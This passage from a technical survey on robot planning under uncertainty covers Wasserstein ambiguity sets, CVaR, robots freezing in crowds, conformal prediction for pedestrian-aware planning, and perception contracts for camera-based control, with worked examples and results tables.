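The inequality allows for errors that are usually tiny and occasionally huge. For example, with a margin of 0.50 m, the shelf could be 1.02 m away 96.2% of the time and 0.50 m away the other 3.8%. The mean and standard deviation are still 1.00 m and 0.10 m, but the probability of reaching the shelf is nearly four times the limit. The worst case is plausible, since a camera that occasionally mistakes the wall behind the shelf for the shelf makes errors of roughly this kind, but most sensors' errors are far less severe most of the time.

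*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) also divides a total risk budget among obstacles and time steps. The budget limits the worst-case probability of hitting any obstacle or leaving the permitted area.

### Learning a set of distributions from samples

An agent with recorded data can do better than a mean and a variance. It can estimate the distribution from samples and guard against every distribution close to the estimate. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as a pile of sand. It is the least average distance that someone would have to move the sand to turn one distribution into the other. An ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen radius ε of the estimate. (Squaring the distances before averaging, and taking the square root afterwards, penalises long moves more heavily. The figures below use this version.)

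To check a plan, the planner finds the distribution in the set with the highest probability of collision. It moves probability into the obstacle, starting with whatever is nearest, until it reaches the limit set by the radius. Suppose the estimate puts the robot exactly 0.20 m from an obstacle and the radius ε is 0.02 m. Moving 1% of the probability by 0.20 m uses up the whole radius, since √(0.01 × 0.20²) = 0.02, so the worst-case collision probability is 1%. It would be 4% with a radius of 0.04 m and 100% with a radius of 0.20 m, at which point the set would no longer give any useful information.

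Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-To-Propagate*, apply this to robots with nonlinear dynamics and unknown noise. They draw a box around some of the samples and divide it into a few cells. They then estimate the distribution by counting the remaining samples in each cell and placing all of the cell's probability at its centre. The counts also give confidence intervals for the cells' true probabilities, which determine how large the radius must be. A separate bound covers the probability that a sample falls outside the box.

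The set also has to move forward in time. The Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. The planner passes each point of the estimated distribution through the dynamics and enlarges the radius:

new radius = L × (state radius + noise radius)

The planner merges points to keep their number down, which adds another small term. It only needs to simulate a handful of points at each step, so it can check thousands of candidate actions quickly. The drawback is that the radius grows as if every error were always multiplied by the largest possible factor.

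### Why the set must be learned again

In the hardest of the five test problems, the robot is a tractor with a trailer, and a small neural network describes its motion. Figueiredo and colleagues certified a Lipschitz constant of 1.21 for the network. A typical plan has about 90 steps, and 1.21⁹⁰ is about 28 million, so an initial radius of one millionth of a unit would grow to about 28 units, twice the width of the test area.

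A better estimate of L does not solve the problem. The true constant appears to be about 1.105, which still gives a factor of about 8,000 over 90 steps.

Their planner instead restarts the estimate along the way. It grows a tree of possible plans, where each node is the ambiguity set that a sequence of actions leads to. When the sets become too large to pass the safety check, the planner picks a promising node and simulates its whole sequence of actions many times with fresh noise. It learns a new, tight set from the states where those simulations end, and grows the next tree from there. On the tractor-trailer, the successful plans used about ten such estimates, or one every nine steps if evenly spaced, and over nine steps the radius grows by a factor of less than six.

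A looser constant removes much of this benefit. A cruder calculation gives L = 1.65, which multiplies the radius by about 90 over nine steps. With that value, the planner's success rate on the tractor-trailer fell from 100% to 5%.

The table compares the planner with ε-RandUP-RRT over 20 trials per problem. ε-RandUP-RRT simulates 1,000 random particles and checks that a padded outline around them misses every obstacle. Both planners had a safe reference path to guide their search, and the times don't include computing that path.

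| Problem | State variables | Learn-To-Propagate | ε-RandUP-RRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that switches between five modes | 2 | 100%, 0.08 s | 0% |
| Vehicle in a maze | 3 | 100%, 1.6 s | 85%, 31 s |
| Vehicle in a larger maze | 3 | 100%, 2.2 s | 80%, 9.6 s |
| Tractor with trailer | 4 | 100%, 56 s | 0%, stopped after 2 minutes |
| Point moving in three dimensions | 6 | 100%, 1.3 s | 100%, 2.0 s |

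Without re-learning, the same planner solved none of the five problems, even with the same total number of search iterations. This is the most informative comparison. The comparison with ε-RandUP-RRT is harder to interpret because Figueiredo and colleagues used the same padding of 0.3 on every problem. That much padding could rule out many safe paths in the first problem, which has a 4-by-4 area crowded with 1-by-1 obstacles.

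With at least 99.99% confidence, every plan meets a 5% limit on the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step. This is much weaker than a 5% limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the journey. By Boole's inequality, a 90-step plan would need a limit of about 0.06% per step to guarantee 5% overall. The plans did far better than their guarantee, with no unsafe states in 5,000 simulated runs, but the noise was very small, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less in every problem.

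The guarantee covers unknown noise but not wrong dynamics. In the tractor-trailer problem, the neural network was the system under test, so the result doesn't cover any difference between the network and a real tractor. The method also needs a lot of data: by the tenth restart, it simulates 110,000 runs and uses a new noise sample at every step of each. The samples have to come from the true distribution, which rules out frames from the bent camera. Conformal prediction also sets margins from recorded errors, but without estimating a whole distribution.

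### Failures of different severity

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that limits on the probability of failure, called chance constraints, suit events that either happen or do not, such as a collision, but not costs that vary. A chance constraint ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold, so it can treat a scratch and a wreck alike. For many tasks, the paper also rejects the two most common alternatives, planning for the average cost and planning for the worst case. An average can hide rare disasters, and a car that plans for the worst case would never drive.

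They recommend a family of measures that includes conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At a level of 5%, CVaR is the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose two routes each have a 1% chance of an accident, which costs $100 on one route and $10,000 on the other. Both routes meet a 5% limit on the probability of an accident. Their CVaRs are $20 and $2,000, because accidents make up a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes.

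CVaR also handles combined risks better than a chance constraint does. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of causing $100 of damage. Each robot alone passes a rule that damage may occur at most 5% of the time, but together they fail it, because at least one of them causes damage 7.8% of the time. The robots' separate CVaRs are $80 each, and their joint CVaR is $103, less than the sum. Majumdar and Pavone treat it as a basic requirement that the measured risk of running two robots never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Bank regulators on the Basel Committee made a similar change in 2014, replacing value at risk, a threshold measure like a chance constraint, with CVaR.

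For the shelf, CVaR makes little difference. Setting the margin to the average of the worst 1% of errors gives 0.267 m instead of 0.233 m. The two margins are close because a normal distribution has thin tails, so errors that exceed the limit seldom exceed it by much. CVaR matters more when large errors are common, but then it is also harder to estimate. Only ten of 1,000 recorded errors are in the worst 1%, and one extreme error can dominate their average.

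A planner can also keep probability limits and set a different one for each kind of failure. In another version of the flight to Bedford, Ono and colleagues allow a 1% chance of missing the scenic area or the destination, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. This works if someone can list the failures in advance and rank them. Some recent systems use CVaR instead. For example, *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) trains a robot to keep the CVaR of its safety cost within bounds as it moves among people.

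### Robots that freeze

Chance constraints can also leave a robot with no acceptable plan. Suppose the standard deviation of a pedestrian's predicted position grows by 0.3 m every second. Three seconds ahead, a 1% margin extends 2.1 m to either side, so one person in the middle of a 4 m corridor blocks it. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Stopping may not be safe either, since people can walk into a stationary robot.

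Much of the uncertainty in this example comes from a poor model of people. Pedestrians make room for one another and for robots, but a predictor that treats each person separately ignores this. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it expects such cooperation, and develops a joint model of how people and the robot avoid each other. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) goes further, arguing that even a robot that knew everyone's future path exactly could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. In a dense crowd, the gap the robot needs may not exist until the robot starts to move into it. Relying on cooperation is dangerous, however, if a person doesn't notice the robot, for example because they are looking at a phone.

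In other cases the robot does know too little, and failing to find a safe plan is the correct result. Vahs and colleagues note that a robot too uncertain about its own position can guarantee neither that it is safe nor that it has reached its goal. It must gather information first, even if that takes it away from the goal.

Overstating the uncertainty can make a planner accept a dangerous plan when the obstacle is small. Near a wall, it only makes the robot keep a larger margin than it needs, because a larger spread always means a larger margin. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a pedestrian, so that their predicted positions coincide, and a collision means coming within 0.5 m. If the standard deviation of their relative position is 0.5 m in each direction, the computed probability of a collision is 39%. If someone raises the standard deviation to 5 m to be careful, the probability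 is spread over so large an area that only 0.5% is within 0.5 m of the robot, and the plan passes a 1% limit.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) found in simulation that a robot froze when it overstated its uncertainty about other objects' movements and understated its uncertainty about its own position. When it overstated both, the computed risk was too low and the robot drove aggressively. A chance constraint therefore needs calibrated uncertainty, and deliberately overstating uncertainty is not a safe substitute.

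A planner can also estimate the uncertainty of the quantity its decision depends on. *Don't Risk It!* (2026) trains a robot equipped with a laser scanner on examples of safe and unsafe paths, so that it learns the uncertainty in each candidate path's safety rather than in the whole scene. In dense crowds, the robot collided and froze less than the leading methods it was compared with.

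## Conformal prediction and decisions calibrated on past errors

The margins in a chance-constrained plan depend on the accuracy of the probability distribution used to compute them. Conformal prediction sets the margin from a record of the model's past errors, without assuming a distribution or relying on the model's predicted spread. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s. For each prediction, it constructs a prediction set that contains the true value with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model produces large sets.

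### From recorded errors to a bound

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is higher when the prediction is worse, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions.
3. Sort the k scores from smallest to largest, choose a risk δ, and take the score at rank (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This score is the bound.
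4. For a new case, the prediction set is every value that would have a score no higher than the bound.

Suppose engineers record 99 approaches to a shelf and note how far the camera overestimated the distance each time. For a risk of 5%, they use the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 0.18 m, a robot that estimates a distance of 1.00 m should drive at most 0.82 m.

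The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new case and the recorded ones would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if it is one of the five largest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

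Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Errors that grow as dust collects on a lens are not exchangeable.

If someone knocks the robot's camera mount out of line before the engineers record the errors, the margin covers the resulting 0.10 m offset because all 99 errors include it. If this happens after they record the errors, the margin is too small and the method gives no warning.

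### How many errors a journey needs

If the rank is higher than k, no recorded error has that rank, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at a risk of 5% therefore needs at least 19 errors, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest of them. If the robot uses Boole's inequality to divide the 5% equally over 20 steps, each step has a risk of 0.25% and needs at least 399 errors.

Scoring each recorded trajectory by its largest error at any step avoids dividing the risk among the steps. Each trajectory then has one score and the whole 5% risk applies to that score, so 19 trajectories are enough. However, every step gets the same bound. Predictions are usually worst at the last step, so the robot keeps an unnecessarily wide margin at the first. Designers can reduce this excess margin by dividing each step's error by a typical error for that step, estimated from separate data, before taking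 the largest.

### Putting the bound into a planner

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply the method to robots and cars moving among pedestrians. A neural network predicts each person's path, and calibration gives a bound C for each future step. The planner then requires

c(x, ŷ) ≥ L · C

where x is the robot's planned state and ŷ is the person's predicted position. The function c measures safety and must not fall below zero, and L is the fastest rate at which c can change as the person's position changes. If c is the distance to the person minus 0.5 m, then L is 1. With a bound of 0.8 m, the robot must stay 1.3 m from the predicted position. As long as the person is within 0.8 m of that position, the real gap is at least 0.5 m.

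The robot carries out the first action of its plan, observes where everyone is and plans again. The safety guarantee for the whole journey then requires only that every one-step prediction stay within its bound and that the planner find an acceptable plan every time. Replanning also makes the robot less cautious, because predictions for the near future have smaller bounds. In a simulation with three pedestrians and 20 steps, it reduced the path's average score, where lower is better, from 414 to 367.

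The bounds in that simulation were wider than necessary. All 20 contained the true positions in 498 of 500 test runs, although a 5% risk would have allowed 25 failures. Errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, so adding their probabilities with Boole's inequality overestimates the chance that at least one bound fails.

In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and broke its safety constraint in one run out of 100. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. Each run had 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the risk over only 30 because they had limited calibration data. Even with 30 steps, each bound was the second-largest of 1,500 recorded errors. They also let the planner violate the margin, with a penalty, when it could not find a plan that kept to the margin.

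### What an average can hide

Coverage of 95% is an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of pedestrians walk steadily and 10% suddenly run. A bound that covers every walker but only half of the runners has 95% coverage, and all its failures are among the runners, the people the robot is most likely to hit.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, note that no method can use a finite amount of data to guarantee coverage separately for every possible input. Designers can get a separate guarantee for each group they define in advance if they have enough data for that group. Of 99 recorded pedestrians, only about ten would be runners, but a 5% bound for runners needs at least 19 of them.

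The average is also taken over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 99 recorded errors and a 5% risk, there is about a 9% chance that the bound covers less than 92% of new cases. Engineers who want confidence in their particular bound can choose a higher rank among the recorded errors.

Some methods guarantee a limit on a different average, such as the expected share of hazardous pixels that a map misses. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) calibrates maps this way for a rover that plans from satellite images. In tests, this cut hazardous violations by up to about half. But a map that misses 5% of the hazardous pixels may have missed a little of every crater's edge or all of one small crater, which the rover could then drive into.

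### When the robot's path changes its errors

A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability. Suppose engineers drive a robot through several rooms, record its perception errors and enlarge the obstacles on its map by a bound based on those errors. The robot now takes wider turns and sees the furniture from new angles, where its errors may be larger. If the engineers update the bound using errors recorded along the new paths, the paths change again.

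Model exploitation creates a similar problem. A learned dynamics model calibrated on ordinary actions can make much larger errors on the actions a search selects than it made during calibration.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) deal with the changing viewpoint by scoring whole rooms instead of single observations. Their four-legged robot has a depth camera and a pre-trained network that draws boxes around chairs. They generated 400 simulated rooms and ran the network from 2,000 fixed robot states in each. A room's score is the smallest distance they must move the boxes' sides outwards so that the boxes contain every visible chair from all 2,000 states. The planner chooses among the same states, so the bound covers any path it takes. This requires the rooms to be exchangeable, but not the views along the path.

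Dixit and colleagues allowed a 15% probability that the boxes would fail to contain an obstacle somewhere in a new room. They also wanted to be 99% sure that this limit held for their set of calibration rooms. With 400 rooms, that requires choosing the rank for a risk of about 11%. The resulting bound was 0.75 m.

Expanding every box outwards by 0.75 m could block much of an 8-by-8 m room, but as the robot moves, it stops treating a place as occupied once any view shows it to be free. In a room where the bound holds, this is safe because the bound holds for all the views at once. The planner also rejects any state from which a collision would be unavoidable.

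They compared this method with the network's raw output, with a version of the network fine-tuned on similar rooms, and with a conformal bound on errors averaged over the robot's states. The averaged bound was only 0.05 m. In 100 new simulated rooms the robot had no collisions with the 0.75 m bound, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the alternatives. Dixit and colleagues also changed how strongly the planner favoured getting closer to the goal:

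| Bound | Weight on remaining distance | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over states | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged over states | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Covers every state | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Covers every state | 10 | 2% | 0% |

With the averaged bound, the robot missed obstacles in far more than 15% of the rooms. It still collided less often at the higher weight, presumably because many of the missed obstacles were not in its way. The averaged bound happened to keep collisions within a 15% limit in these rooms, but a planner setting unrelated to perception changed the collision rate sevenfold, so nobody could have relied on the bound to do so.

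In a real room with 30 chair arrangements, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with the full method but collided in half of them with the averaged bound. An extended version of the paper (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. The robot collided in 3 of 15 trials with the full method and 10 of 15 with the averaged bound. The full method's 20% collision rate is above the 15% limit, but a robot with a true rate of 15% would collide in at least three of 15 trials about 40% of the time. Strictly, the guarantee doesn't cover either set of real trials, because all the calibration rooms were simulated. The depth camera was meant to keep the difference between simulated and real observations small.

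Better predictions reduce the bound, but training leaves fewer rooms for calibration. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 of the 400 rooms for fine-tuning and 200 for calibration, the bound fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal 94% of the time. With 300 for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the bound rose to 0.93 m and the success rate was 76%. With a smaller calibration set, the bound has to be taken from nearer the top of the ranked calibration errors to give the same confidence.

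### People who react to the robot

Scoring whole rooms works because chairs stay where they are. Pedestrians, however, may stop, speed up or step aside when a robot approaches, so the robot's plan affects the movements it has to predict. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the plan has no such effect, and suggest that this assumption roughly holds for a car that drives cautiously.

One response is to keep adjusting the bound while the robot is moving. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed such a method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It slightly raises the risk used to choose the rank after each set that contains the truth, and sharply lowers it after each miss. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a success raises the risk by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0095, so the changes cancel out when one set in 20 misses.

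*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applied adaptive conformal prediction to robots. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive prediction regions to block unsafe actions in a planner that has access to only part of the state.

The adaptive method needs no assumption about how people behave, but it guarantees only the long-run frequency of misses. Prediction sets that contain every possible position 95% of the time and are empty the other 5% would meet a 95% coverage guarantee but be useless to a robot.

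Widening the margin after a miss can also be the wrong response. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) points out that a pedestrian who steps aside for a robot departs from the predicted path but leaves the robot more room. It instead estimates which pedestrians are likely to respond to the robot and uses these estimates to adjust a cautious navigation policy.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek a guarantee that holds in every round of data collection, not just on average over the long run. Suppose a car's first plan allows for a pedestrian straying up to 2 m from the predicted path. Engineers run the plan many times and find that a bound of 1.2 m would have been enough. They can't just adopt 1.2 m, because a less cautious plan may change how the pedestrian walks.

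They therefore add to the bound the farthest that the change of plan could move the pedestrian. Suppose each change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration moves the pedestrian by at most 0.5 m over the whole encounter. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the bound has to be 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 m. Repeating the process lets the car reduce its margin gradually, with a valid guarantee in every round.

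For a 5% risk and 99% confidence in each calibration, the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use requires more than 900 runs in every round. The guarantee also requires knowing how sensitive pedestrians are to the car. A slight change in the car's speed may determine whether a person crosses or waits, in which case no useful limit on that sensitivity exists.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a simpler loop that calibrates the margin, runs the new planner, records how people respond and calibrates again. They prove that the loop settles if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One is how much people's paths change when the margin changes, and the other is how much the calibrated margin changes when the paths do. If the product is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the final result. Once the loop settles, the robot's margin matches the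 behaviour it produces.

The proof measures changes in people's paths by the Wasserstein distance, and Binny and Dixit argue that the second sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That seems optimistic. Suppose 95.5% of people stray 0.5 m from their predicted paths and the rest stray 2 m, so the 95% bound is 0.5 m. If another 1% of people stray 2 m, the average change is only 0.015 m, but the bound rises to 2 m. In simulations with two and three agents, the loop still raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

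### Calibrating the decision itself

A robot has no need to predict every pedestrian accurately if most of them are nowhere near its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore do without prediction sets and calibrate the planner's behaviour. Their conformal controller adjusts a number λ that makes the planner more cautious when it is low and bolder when it is high. After each step, the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 and sets

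λ′ = λ + η(ε − loss)

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. A loss above the target makes the planner more cautious, and a loss below it makes the planner bolder.

If we add up these changes over t steps, λ has moved by η times the difference between tε and the total loss. The total loss can therefore greatly exceed tε only if λ falls very far. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a safe setting, λ_safe, such that keeping λ at or below it for K steps brings the average loss over those steps down to ε or less. This stops λ from falling more than Kη below λ_safe, and gives

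average loss ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K] / t

where λ₁ is the initial setting. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary, provided that the safe setting exists. For example, let ε be 0.05, η be 0.1 and K be 5, with λ starting 1 above the safe setting. The average loss is then at most 0.20 after 100 steps and 0.065 after 1,000.

If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the same numbers allow 20 collisions in the first 100 steps and an average of one every 20 steps in the long run. The controller becomes more cautious only after a loss has occurred, so it can't prevent any single disaster. It is better suited to frequent, minor failures. In one simulation, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and fails more often as the belt speeds up. With a target of 5% failed grasps, the controller did as well as one that was given the right speed in advance.

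For a robot among pedestrians, Lekeufack and colleagues base the loss on the distance to the nearest person, so the controller can react before a collision. The target is an average distance of at least 2 m. Here λ is the weight on staying away from people, so a higher value means more caution and the sign of the update changes. They tested the robot on a recorded video of a busy pedestrian crossing:

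| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes, in all three runs |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 100, 500 or 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | No |
| Fixed high weight on avoiding people | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |

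The adaptive sets grew whenever the predictor was wrong about anyone, including people far from the robot, and often left the robot with no path. The controller reacted only to how close people came. A guarantee on an average still allows close approaches, and in the controller's three successful runs the robot spent at least a tenth of its time less than 2 m from someone. The theory also doesn't indicate that a step size of 50 would lead to a collision and 100 would not.

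These nine runs used one video, one starting point and one goal, so they illustrate the method rather than establish how often it works. The comparison may also be unfair to the adaptive sets. In some of the runs that used them, a pedestrian walked into the stationary robot, but the pedestrians were recorded without the robot there and so couldn't step around it.

Designers with suitable records can instead calibrate λ before the robot starts. They choose the boldest setting whose average loss over n recorded cases is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. With 99 cases and a 5% target, they choose the boldest setting that fails in at most four cases. The expected loss in the next case is then at most 5%, if the cases are exchangeable and a bolder setting never reduces the loss. But the designers need to know how each recorded case would have turned out under other settings, which usually requires a simulator.

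### Sets or probabilities

A planner that receives a prediction set usually picks the action with the best worst case over the set. Kiyani and colleagues show that this is the right choice for an agent that sets a risk limit α and wants the highest utility it can guarantee with probability 1 − α, which is a form of value at risk.

Suppose the agent knows only that the set has coverage of 1 − α. The most it can guarantee for an action is then that action's lowest payoff across the outcomes in the set. A higher guarantee could fail too often, since the outcome with the lowest payoff might have most of the probability. The agent should therefore choose the action whose lowest payoff is highest.

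This agent can reduce a whole distribution to a set without losing anything useful. An agent with full knowledge of the probabilities could choose the best action and guarantee a certain utility. The set of all outcomes in which that action earns at least that utility has the required coverage, and choosing by the worst case within the set guarantees at least the same utility.

But this set depends on the agent's utilities, so a set built only from prediction errors will generally be worse. Kiyani and colleagues give an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, that builds sets from a model's estimated probabilities and the agent's utilities, then calibrates them on recorded cases. Coverage has to reach 1 − α only on average, so the algorithm can give some cases, such as individual patients in medicine, less protection where caution would greatly reduce utility. Kiyani and colleagues note that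 the method extends to separate guarantees for groups chosen in advance.

Someone who maximises expected utility would reject the agent's goal. In the folder example, the copy is 98% likely to be complete. With a 5% risk limit, a set containing only "complete" has enough coverage, so the agent deletes the folder, although the expected value of deleting it is −19.02. Value at risk, like a chance constraint, ignores how bad the excluded outcome is. With a 1% limit, the set must also include "incomplete", and the agent leaves the folder alone. The decision depends on the chosen limit, whereas expected utility derives the required confidence of about 99.9% from the values at stake.

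Kiyani and colleagues accept that an expected-utility maximiser should use calibrated probabilities and act on them as if they were correct. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that a conformal set does not indicate which of its members are more credible, so an agent that wants to weigh them has to get that information elsewhere.

The case for sets is stronger when the probabilities are unreliable. Suppose the coding agent reports 99.95% confidence after every copy, although 2% of copies fail. An expected-utility maximiser using this figure will delete the original. But if one of 99 recorded copies failed, the conformal set for a 1% risk contains both "complete" and "incomplete", whatever confidence the agent reports. Sets also need less data for complicated outcomes such as a pedestrian's path, where 19 recorded trajectories are enough for a set with 95% coverage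 but far too few to calibrate a distribution over all possible paths.

*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) combines the two approaches by minimising expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage. If the set contains only "complete" and has 95% coverage, the worst distribution gives "incomplete" the remaining 5%. Deleting would then be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05, so the agent leaves the folder alone. This method accounts for how bad a failure would be without trusting the model's probabilities, but it needs a lot of data when a failure would be very harmful. The agent would need more than 1,000 recorded copies without a failure before it could justify deleting the folder.

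The outcome may also depend on the action, as when a pedestrian waits for a car that accelerates but crosses in front of one that slows down. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach of Kiyani and colleagues by giving each action its own prediction set and choosing the action with the best worst case. Each recorded encounter shows the pedestrian's response to only one action, so the sets for actions the car has rarely taken are the hardest to calibrate.

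## Perception contracts

With a perception contract, engineers start from the safety requirement, work out how much error the controller can tolerate in each state, and then test whether the perception module stays within that tolerance. Conformal methods work in the opposite order, starting from the module's errors and giving the planner whatever margin those errors require.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach for vehicles that steer by camera. It is hard to write a precise specification for a network that finds lanes, because a lane is hard to define in terms of pixels. It is much easier to specify that the car as a whole must not leave its lane. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) worked out the theory and introduced the name.

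### How much error a controller can tolerate

Suppose a car is y metres to the right of the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. At each step the controller steers back by half the offset that the camera reports, and wind moves the car by up to 0.1 m either way. If the camera's error is e, the next offset is

y′ = y − ½(y + e) + wind = ½y − ½e + wind

The engineers want the car to stay within 1.2 m of the centre. A set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside is an invariant set. With a perfect camera, the offsets from −1.2 to 1.2 m form one, since a car at 1.2 m moves to 0.7 m at most. With an imperfect camera, the set remains invariant if ½|y| + ½|e| + 0.1 never exceeds 1.2, which means

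|e| ≤ 2.2 − |y|

The contract allows the camera an error of up to 2.2 m at the centre but only 1.0 m at the edge. A single limit for all positions would have to be 1.0 m, which would rule out a camera whose largest error falls steadily from 1.5 m at the centre to 0.5 m at the edge, even though the car is safe with that camera.

The tolerance also depends on the controller. A controller that steered back by a quarter of the reported offset could tolerate an error of 4.4 m at the centre but only 0.8 m at the edge.

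### Conformance and correctness

Let f be the dynamics, g the controller and h the perception module, so that h(x, c) is the module's output in state x under conditions c, such as the lighting and weather. For an invariant set R, a perception contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs, and has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: for every state x in R and all the conditions c considered, h(x, c) is in M(x).
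2. Correctness: for every state x in R and every output z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) is in R.

If conformance and correctness both hold, a system that starts in R stays there. Conformance guarantees that the module's first output is in M(x), so correctness guarantees that the next state is in R, and the same argument applies to each state after that. A contract for a software tool can take the same form. For example, a copy command's contract can require that it report success only if it wrote every file.

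Correctness involves only the controller and the dynamics, which engineers have as code and equations, so they can prove it with software. Conformance involves every image the camera might capture, and Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove it and engineers can only test it on images for which they know the true state.

Such tests can still reveal more than watching the car for accidents. An error that does no harm on a dry road might send the car out of its lane on a wet one. If the engineers derived the contract for both surfaces, they can detect that error while the car is on a dry road.

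### Working back from the requirement

Hsieh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated electric car that used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. The lane's edges were 2.0 m from its centre, and the car started within 1.2 m of the centre and 15° of the lane's direction. They divided these states into a grid and fitted a linear function to LaneNet's outputs in each cell to correct for any systematic bias. An optimiser found the smallest departure from the fitted value that would break the requirement, and the contract permitted only smaller departures. Finally, a program verifier checked the actual controller code against the contract.

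In several cells of the finest grid, the contract permitted more than 90% of LaneNet's test outputs. Near the centre of the lane it permitted a very small share, because Hsieh and colleagues had chosen to base their proof on the requirement that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increase from one step to the next. In the one-dimensional example, the matching requirement is that the car never moves further from the centre, which gives |e| ≤ |y| − 0.2.

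| Offset from the centre | Error allowed if the car must stay within 1.2 m | Error allowed if the car must never move further out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.2 m | Impossible even with no error |
| 0.2 m | 2.0 m | 0 m |
| 0.6 m | 1.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |

The low-scoring cells formed a diagonal band across the grid. Hsieh and colleagues argue that failing near the centre matters little because the car is then well placed, but the band also included cars well away from the centre whose heading error cancelled their offset in the combined measure. A better-chosen invariant might make the low-scoring cells provable.

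Smaller cells raised the scores, because the worst state in a cell sets the tolerance for the whole cell. Scores also rose when the tests used only two-lane roads instead of roads with two, four and six lanes, because LaneNet's outputs then varied less.

Astorga and colleagues replaced the grid with rules that a decision-tree learner proposes. A verifier searches for a state and a permitted output that would take the car out of the invariant set. If it finds such a pair, the learner proposes new rules that exclude it.

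### Finding the conditions in which perception is good enough

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from the module's recorded outputs and search for the conditions in which they are accurate enough. Their algorithm, DaRePC, repeats three steps:

1. Sample states and conditions, run the perception module on them, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of its outputs.
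2. Compute every state that the system could reach if the module gave any permitted output at each step.
3. Stop if all these states meet the requirement. If at some moment none of them does, report a counterexample. Otherwise, divide the starting states into smaller groups, remove the conditions in which perception is worst, and return to step 1.

By a standard inequality, the algorithm needs ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples for the true share of conforming outputs to be at most ε below the measured share with probability 1 − δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is about 34,500 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies only to samples that were not used to fit the contract, but DaRePC fits and measures on the same ones.

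In the first test, a simulated aircraft with six state variables lands by camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. Li and colleagues varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a set of conditions in which the contract met the requirement and contained 92.4% of the module's outputs, against a target of 90%.

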